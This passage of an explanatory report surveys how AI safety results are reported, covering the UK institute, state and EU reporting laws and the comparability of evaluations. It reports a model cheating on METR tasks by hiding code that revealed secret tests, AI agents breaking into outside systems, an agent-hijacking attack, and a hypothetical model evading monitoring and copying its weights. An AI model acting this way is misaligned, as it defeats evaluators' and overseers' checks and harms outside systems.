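Coverage has narrowed since 2024. Nearly everything in the table concerns hacking or how models behave during hacking tests. When the institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, the minister responsible, Kyle (2025), listed chemical and biological weapons among the risks it would focus on. But its two posts on biology in October 2026 covered a way to filter training data and whether coding agents can rebuild biological software. Results on weapons may be too dangerous to publish in detail. If so, their absence doesn't show that the risk is low. The table also includes no Google model, though AISI and Google DeepMind announced a closer partnership in December 2025. AISI does plan to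 run Zero Energy on other companies' models.

### Who can stop AISI from publishing?

Ministers can probably decide whether AISI publishes. It is a directorate of DSIT, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, not an independent regulator. The UK also has no general AI law that could require the institute to publish. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported in autumn 2026 that the bill expected since 2024 had still not appeared.

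The closest thing AISI has to a deadline is for publishing proposed international standards, not test results. The office of the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised that the institute would publish details of those standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

It is unclear whether a developer can block or edit what AISI publishes about its models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls its agreements with both institutes voluntary. Even without a formal veto, a company that disliked a publication could refuse AISI early access to its next model, and AISI would know this when deciding what to publish. Several of the 2026 posts make OpenAI and Anthropic look bad, which suggests that companies don't use any such power freely. But outsiders can't see what AISI left out. When METR reviews Anthropic's reports,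 it states whether the company could redact the review. AISI could settle much of the question by doing the same.

Private findings sometimes reach the public through the company. OpenAI disclosed in the same 2025 post that the US centre had found two new vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent. Combined with an attack that hijacks the agent, they let the testers take control about half the time. OpenAI presented this as an example of successful cooperation. A company has much less reason to volunteer a weakness it hasn't repaired than one it has.

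### Why AISI carried on when the US centre stopped

The two institutes differ most obviously in funding. DSIT plans to give AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the next four years. Many news stories report the four-year total of £240 million. The US centre's regular allocation is $10 million a year.

Published comparisons of the AISI and US centre budgets disagree because they use different figures. Transformer's "almost six times" is based on a US budget of $15 million, which includes part of the US centre's loan. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts the US centre's budget at one-eighth of AISI's. At about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is 5.9 times $15 million, and £60 million is 8 times $10 million, so both ratios fit the official British figures. Mint's *AI oversight* compares £66 million with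 $10 million, which would make AISI's budget nearly nine times the US centre's.

The gap is likely to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* confirms that the money was part of the October Budget. The announcement didn't specify a spending period. If spread over the last three years of the existing plan, the money would raise AISI's annual budget by two-thirds.

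AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, by Transformer's count. A larger institute can test more models and still have people free to write up the results. Size explains how much AISI publishes but not why it was allowed to continue, since the American centre was already small when it was publishing before the June 2026 halt.

Access and the law can't explain the difference either. OpenAI's agreements with both institutes are voluntary. No statute requires either institute to publish, and in both countries politicians make that decision.

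British politicians have so far wanted AISI to be heard. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. On 30 November 2026, Burnham had the institute publish a letter briefing him on the risks. In it, AISI warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The warning was awkward for the government, which had just announced a large package to spread the use of AI.

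Britain's security services have also used published results. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, advised businesses to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. US officials had responded to similar abilities by moving the measurements into a classified process, but the British example shows that a government can take the danger seriously and still publish the scores.

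Publishing also carries little political risk for Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so a bad result does not damage a leading British company, much as the US centre could report freely on Chinese models. That could change. The package that included AISI's £120 million also included a biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government therefore has some reason not to annoy the two companies, and AISI has no legal protection if ministers come to think that way.

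### The Hiroshima reports and the Seoul promises

International reporting by companies also relies on voluntary commitments. In 2023, through the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a reporting framework in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk.

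OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), from the first round of reporting, describes the company's scorecards, outside testers and monitoring after release. For GPT-4o, OpenAI had worked with more than 100 red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. The report describes these procedures but mostly refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for results.

The report's stated period is the second quarter of 2025, but it was published on 15 April, two weeks into that quarter, so it cannot be an account of what happened in that period. OpenAI was describing its standing practices, and a company could submit much the same text a year later.

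The OECD has since opened a pilot of a second version, "Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0", and invited developers to submit reports, so the framework is still active. Whether the companies from the first round have reported again matters more for timeliness, and remains unclear. Common questions should make reports easier to compare, unless the new version changes them so much that the first answers no longer match. The framework is weakest at disclosing unfavourable results, because each company writes its own answers and can fully answer a question about testing without revealing any scores.

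The promises from the Seoul summit of May 2024 were more concrete, but they set only one deadline. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they put the frameworks into practice, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

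The Seoul commitments encouraged companies to write safety policies, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had policies that METR could compare. But the commitments did not start a series of reports. They set no deadline after February 2025, and the companies had not agreed on common measures or on an interval for reporting results. The exception for commercial information also gave each company a ready reason to withhold bad news.

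### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes closest to a periodic publication. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Shorter updates now also appear between editions. The *Second Key Update* (2025), for example, covers safeguards and risk management and came out in November, about three months before the second full edition. These updates are a sensible addition to a yearly report because results in this field go out of date within months.

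The series has continued to appear regularly, but the law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the 2026 edition has a narrower focus, on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems. A reader following a subject outside that focus would have to look elsewhere. Editions are also hard to compare because the report is a review of research with no fixed set of tests to repeat, so its figures change with whichever studies have appeared since the last edition.

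The report is unusually well protected from governments that dislike its findings. Its independent writers have editorial control, and the advisory panel, with representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, gives only technical feedback. It also makes no policy recommendations, which gives governments less to object to.

The report can't summarise tests that a company or an institute has kept private, so how informative it is depends on other disclosures. It has also depended on Britain, since AISI coordinated the interim edition. If the British government lost interest in AISI, that could weaken both the country's own testing reports and the most regular international one.

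## Which recurring reports does the law require, and who can read them?

Four sets of rules require frontier developers to report on a schedule, or soon will, and nearly all of these reports go to officials in confidence. California already requires a summary every three months, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 2027. In the European Union, a company that has signed the code of practice must update the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, every six months unless an exception applies. Illinois will also require an annual audit from 2028. The audit report is the only one of these recurring documents that a developer will always have to publish, though the developer can redact it.

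### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Under its interpretation, the law applies to any developer whose models Californians can use, wherever the company is based.

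The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. To qualify, a single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

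The public can read two documents. One is the transparency report that accompanies a new or changed model, in which a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law prescribes no tests or numbers, and the developer decides how large a change has to be before a new report is due. The other is a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the company assesses and manages these risks. A large developer must review its framework every year, but it only has to publish something if it makes a material change. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

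The recurring report is a summary that developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. A developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" without the office's agreement. If a company decided to report once a year, the office could object that this is not reasonable, but the public would probably never hear about the exchange.

The law also doesn't say how often a developer must assess catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, although the developer's framework has to describe its approach to these assessments. The developer has to send a summary of "any assessment", so a company that assessed these risks once a year could argue that it had nothing to summarise in the other three quarters.

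Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce its own annual report for the legislature and the governor. That report covers safety incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form, but not the quarterly summaries, so Californians have no right to learn even how many summaries the office received.

A large developer that fails to publish or send a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue for. The same penalty applies if the developer breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made those statements reasonably and in good faith. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) stress the penalty for breaking a framework, because it makes a company's commitments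 legally binding once they are in the framework.

In principle, this could turn a voluntary reporting schedule into an enforceable one. A developer that promised in its framework to publish a risk report every six months would be breaking the law if it stopped. But the developer could instead put that promise in a separate voluntary document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the Risk Report schedule, as a separate voluntary document.

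### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill that produced it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's text, including the thresholds, the transparency report and the summary due every three months. As introduced in January, the bill differs from California's text in ways that affect whether the reports last.

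The most important difference is that a developer can move to another schedule only if the regulator agrees. The regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers will fund it in shares that the department sets. Its funding is therefore more secure than that of the federal testing centre, whose budget depends on Congress. The office can also write new rules on reporting and publication, so it could require more disclosure without new legislation. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation.

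New York also keeps the summaries confidential. The bill's exemption from the freedom-of-information law refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422, which looks like a slip from adapting California's text. If the mismatch survived into the signed version, a journalist might use it to argue for access, but the bill separately requires the office to set up a confidential way to submit the summaries. The office's own annual report, due from 2028, may include any information the office considers relevant to model safety. That could include a general account of what the summaries contain, which California's office has no instruction to publish.

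Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins a year later. The Act sets no separate start date for the three-monthly summaries, so on a plain reading they begin in 2027. Developers send them to the state's emergency management agency, which must agree to any other schedule. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* highlights another addition, a requirement that the risk summaries in a transparency report be machine-readable so that others can check a developer's claims more easily.

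Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between the three state laws. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

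From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first one could appear well into 2028 or later.

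The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, not whether its models are safe. The audit covers the section of the Act that requires companies to send summaries every three months, so an auditor who finds that a company has stopped sending them should report a material deviation. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a company is still sending them. The audit could let the public find out, though it still wouldn't see the summaries themselves.

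The company makes the redactions itself, on the usual grounds of trade secrets, security and public safety. It is unclear whether Illinois officials can insist on the full text. One clause gives them access to the report "with redactions", while another exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public disclosure.

### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so the EU covers more models. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act itself doesn't say how often developers must do any of these things.

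The interval comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, describing the risks it assessed, the safeguards it chose and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must update the report whenever it has grounds to think those reasons no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must also meet the six-month deadline.

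Each exception to the six-month rule is sensible, but together they weaken it considerably. A company that always had a stronger model within a month of release would never owe an update on the old one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies carry out the code's risk process around major deployment decisions, such as a new model or a significant update. For a company that releases models often, the process will probably work this way in practice.

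The exception for an unchanged model is the riskiest, because the assessment can still go out of date. The code partly covers this case by still requiring a signatory to update its report when it learns of a new weakness. But a fixed date for updates would force a company to look for problems it hasn't yet noticed.

The public sees less because signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports and updates only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company may therefore meet the six-month deadline without publishing anything.

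The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Kodama and Chen list two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

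Meta declined to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to it. It must show that it complies in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and it may receive more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information, gaining access to models and ordering their recall (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Missing a six-month update doesn't automatically break the Act, because the code is voluntary, but the company would have to show that it had met its legal duties another way.

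### The four sets of rules side by side

| Report | Trigger | Interval | Reader | Maximum penalty | First due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report | New or substantially modified model | None | Public | $1 million per violation | First such release from 1 January 2026 |
| California: internal-use summary | Calendar | Three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | About 1 April 2026 |
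| New York: internal-use summary | Calendar | Three months, or a schedule the regulator accepts | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | About 1 April 2027 |
| Illinois: internal-use summary | Calendar | Three months, or a schedule the agency accepts | Emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million | About 1 April 2027 |
| Illinois: independent audit | Calendar | One year | Public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits begin in 2028; publication within 30 days of receipt |
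| EU: Model Report | New model | None | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaking the AI Act | First new model from 2 August 2025 |
| EU: Model Report update | Calendar, or a relevant change | Six months, with exceptions | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | As above | Six months after the first report |

None of the state laws sets a date for the first summary, so the April dates are estimates that count three months from the day each law takes effect. New York and Illinois also require transparency reports much like California's.

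The American penalties are small for companies of this size. If each missed summary counted as one violation, a developer that sent none for a year would risk at most $4 million in California and $10 million each in New York and Illinois. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the $24 million total would be about 0.1% of revenue, while the EU's maximum penalty would be $600 million.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file statements of their ownership and contact details, renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. A developer that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, which the regulator can impose after a hearing without going to court. Both states publish a list of the companies that have filed. Legislators could have required a similar list for the safety summaries, showing who had sent one but not its contents, so that outsiders could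 see when a summary was late.

### One model's year

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU code and starts using a new model in-house on 1 January 2028, when all four sets of rules will apply. It releases the model on 1 March and makes small changes over the summer. In October the model evades the developer's monitoring and copies its own weights to an outside server, and in November the developer launches an upgraded version. The following reports are due, leaving aside the ownership statements.

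| Date | Report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | Transparency report, probably within a system card | Public |
| 1 March | Model Report | AI Office; perhaps a public summary |
| 1 April | Internal-use summaries | Officials in California, New York and Illinois |
| 1 July | Internal-use summaries | The same officials |
| 1 September | Six-month update of the Model Report | AI Office; perhaps a public summary |
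| 1 October | Internal-use summaries | The three states' officials |
| 13 October | Incident reports, 72 hours after the discovery on 10 October | Officials in New York and Illinois |
| 15 October | Incident report, after five days | AI Office |
| 25 October | Incident report, after 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| 15 November | Transparency report on the upgraded version | Public |
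| 15 November | Updated Model Report | AI Office; perhaps a public summary |
| 30 December | Final incident report, 60 days after the company resolves the incident on 31 October | AI Office |
| 31 December | Audit report, 30 days after the company receives it | Public, with redactions |
| 1 January 2029 | Internal-use summaries | The three states' officials |

Fourteen of these documents are due on a schedule: twelve summaries, one update for the AI Office and one audit. Only the audit has to be public. If the company sent the same text to all three states, there would be six different documents, and five of them could stay confidential. Without Illinois's law, none of the scheduled documents would have to be public.

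The public may not hear about the October incident from any of these reports. California's next annual report would include it only in anonymous, aggregated form. The audit might mention it if the company had violated its framework, but the company could try to redact the passage.

For the first two months of the year, outsiders learn nothing about the model from the scheduled reports. The example is realistic in this respect. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a company uses a model internally for six weeks before release, starting at a random point in a 13-week cycle, the chance that a quarterly deadline falls within that period is a little under one half. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a company also write a risk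 report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would close the gap if regulators received the report promptly.

### Compliance in 2026

Outsiders can check the public documents, most of which have appeared. The clearest potential gap is GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI left out of its system card for GPT-5.4. Whether this broke California's law depends on whether Pro was a new or substantially modified model. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so OpenAI could argue, and may well be legally right, that a version that mainly uses more computing power on each answer is the same model.

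The best-known accusation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by treating the model as highly capable at hacking without applying all the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were needed only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework. Enforcing companies' own frameworks has this weakness because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one.

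Each large developer should have sent California at least two or three quarterly summaries by the autumn of 2026, unless it chose a longer schedule. Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether the summaries have arrived, and the state doesn't have to confirm receipt. Employees are one possible source of this information, since California protects those who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

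The incidents of 2026 exposed a larger gap in California's law, which may not count a break-in by AI agents as a critical safety incident. The law counts only four things: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion. Only the fourth category could plausibly apply, and it excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply, but whether the agents deceived the company in the sense the law requires is debatable.

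The same is true of Anthropic's hacking incidents. California may therefore not have required a report on the most serious known cases of models attacking real outside systems. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their 72-hour deadline may not have applied either. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits these incidents better, but no report on them to the AI Office is public.

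No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 is publicly known, and the Commission has not announced any fine under its rules for general-purpose models. At the beginning of December, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The lack of penalties is therefore weak evidence of compliance, because regulators may not yet have pursued companies that report late or not at all.

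### Can Washington override the states?

Congress could override SB 53, because federal law takes precedence over state law. SB 53 includes a clause stating that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress has so far declined to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to discourage the states by other means. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state rules. The order couldn't repeal a state law by itself. A court would have to find the law invalid, or an agency would need authority from Congress to replace it.

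Hochul still signed New York's final version three months after the order, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July. In WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), he said that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but had "so far been unwilling". No court ruling or federal statute is known to have set aside any of the three laws. They are harder to remove than the federal reporting duty that Trump revoked, because he can't revoke state laws by executive order.

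The state laws also allow for federal rules that are at least as strict. California and New York may let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal standard, but this wouldn't replace the three-monthly summaries. Illinois's provision is broader. It lets a developer comply with the Act through federal rules to the extent that they match it, provided those rules require comparably strong independent audits. The White House accord of September 2026 mentions outside auditors but is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary.

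SB 53 itself contains a less obvious threat, because the law doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a federal contract forbade a company to share information about a model with anyone else, the company could argue that it no longer had to include that model in its reports to California. The New York bill has no such clause. The word "strictly" should keep the exception narrow, but if the contract were classified, the public couldn't check whether the conflict was real.

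## Can results be compared over time, and do independent evaluators fill the gaps?

Readers can rarely compare results published more than a few months apart, because the tests and scoring rules change almost as fast as the models. Independent evaluators have published important findings that companies had not disclosed, but most of them depend on the companies for access, and few keep to a fixed schedule.

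### How a series can break while reports keep appearing

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by a combined score on several tests, changed its index twice in about a week. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it scored 61 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Four days later, Astra scored 55 and Fable 57 on a new version of the index, which added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which the best models already scored near the maximum. Three days after that, both models scored 53 on another version.

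Fable 5.1's score fell by 13 points and it lost its lead because the tests changed. The two models can be compared fairly within each version of the tests, since both took the same ones, but anyone comparing Fable 5.1's first and last scores would think the model had got much worse.

Artificial Analysis said the field was moving too fast for it to wait for a larger update it had planned. It also raised the share of secret test material from 20% to 45% to keep models from memorising the answers. This makes the scores harder to inflate, but outsiders will have more difficulty checking the tests.

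METR handled a similar change more carefully. In January 2026 it enlarged the set of tasks behind its best-known measure from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised the definition or estimated difficulty of another 53 (METR, 2026). The number of long tasks, which take a human eight hours or more, rose from 14 to 31. METR kept the old results online beside the new ones, with its data and code, so readers can see how much the new tasks changed each score. In March it corrected a statistical mistake it had made, which changed the scores again.

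The other remedy is to rerun older models on the new tests, but this takes time and money and is impossible once a developer has withdrawn those models. Without either remedy, reports can keep appearing on time even though readers can barely compare the results in one with those in the next.

### Three estimates for one model

METR's measure is called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. If the horizon is *h* and a human needs time *t* for a task, the fitted chance of success is

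p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon is also an average over very uneven results. According to METR's web page tracking the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

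METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

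The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Each choice assumes something about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would have failed, although some models cheat on tasks they could have solved. Counting them as successes credits the model with a skill it did not show. Leaving them out is fair only if the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. Leaving them out also cost METR all its data on several of the long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

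The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. If horizons double every four months, as they have done recently, the gap represents about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Someone could therefore have used the lowest estimate to show that progress had stalled, or the highest to show that it had exploded.

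METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion was reasonable, but an evaluator who relies on the trend would miss a model that departs from it, and the other scores came from the company under review.

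Cheating rates are also hard to compare across publishers. Sol had the highest rate in METR's tests, but a month later AISI found that the older GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more often than Sol. The two organisations used different tasks, and METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Even a falling rate of misbehaviour would be ambiguous. METR found it partly reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It thought ordinary pre-release tests could not settle the question, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

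The estimates also describe the version of Sol that OpenAI replaced in ChatGPT in August.

### Before and after safeguards

A score can also mislead when readers don't know whether the model's safeguards were on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that companies test every frontier model with and without safeguards and report both results.

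The result without safeguards shows what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting around its protections, while the result with safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get from it. If a company reports only that a protected model gave no useful help with a biological weapon, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. A model that lacks the knowledge needs little further protection, but one that has it needs secure storage for its weights and safeguards that withstand determined attackers.

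Tracking a risk over time also requires results both with and without safeguards, because a rise in harmful help can have different causes that need different fixes. Suppose that a model with safeguards gives useful help with 5% of dangerous requests in one report, and its successor does so with 20% in the next. If the scores without safeguards are the same, the company has weakened its protections. If those scores have risen sharply, the protections may be as good as before, but the underlying model can give more dangerous help.

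The paper's review of leading companies' disclosures found that companies rarely tested both versions, used methods that were not standardised, and often published results too vague to guide policy. It recommends requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, use standard methods and meet a minimum standard of public reporting. Giving the results to governments would avoid telling attackers which protected models are worth breaking, though it would leave the public with less to compare.

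The proposal is practical because evaluators already work this way in some cases. METR received the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one with fewer restrictions, and the US testing centre switched off some safeguards for its July assessment of GLM-5.2. But a company can remove a filter quickly, while undoing a model's training to refuse requests takes more work, so a standard would have to define "before safeguards". Otherwise, two companies could publish results under that label for quite different kinds of model.

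In August 2025 Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a proposed standard for how companies describe their tests, starting with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. STREAM asks companies to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how it was built and graded, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and how humans did on the same questions. It also asks them to state what result would have changed their conclusion.

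These details would let a reader judge whether two scores are comparable, which is impossible from the scores alone. It is unclear whether any developer has adopted STREAM in full, and no American state law requires it.

### What Stanford's index can show about decline

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures how much companies disclose. In each edition, researchers give a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it has made public, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and what it knows about the model's effects.

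| Edition | Companies | Average score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers gathered public information themselves |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 indicators; companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised indicators; Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored for the first time |

Average scores rose sharply and then fell sharply, but neither change simply reflects how open companies were. In 2024 the researchers asked companies for reports, and the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Most of the 21-point rise therefore came from the researchers' request. The public benefited from these disclosures, but they do not show that companies had become more open without being asked.

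The average score fell 18 points in 2025 for at least three reasons. Some companies disclosed less, the researchers added harder questions about data, use and monitoring, and they scored several secretive companies for the first time, including xAI, which received 14 points. Lower scores for the same companies on unchanged questions would be much better evidence that companies are disclosing less than the fall in the average.

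The index also covers more than safety testing, so a company could lose points for hiding its training data in a year when it published more about dangerous capabilities. Although the researchers describe the index as annual, 19 months passed between the second edition and the third.

### Trackers run by outsiders

Independent trackers compare companies on the same tests, which the companies seldom do themselves. METR's time-horizon page is the longest-running independent tracker relevant to dangerous capabilities, and readers can check its update log to see how regularly METR maintained it.

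From March 2025 to early May 2026, METR never went more than 72 days without adding a model. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks. By 2 September it had added nothing for 117 days, and it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a score.

METR had said only that it would update the page "periodically" when it had new measurements, and that readers should not treat the page as a complete record of the best models. Each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR has limited staff. But the timing suggests that the models had become too capable for the tasks to measure. The gap in updates therefore came when capabilities were highest, and it did not mean that progress had slowed.

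METR resumed on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported on a new set of tasks. Some of these take humans far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months.

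The models did much worse when there was no automatic way to check an answer. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. These tests start a second line of evidence, which will become more useful once METR repeats them on later models.

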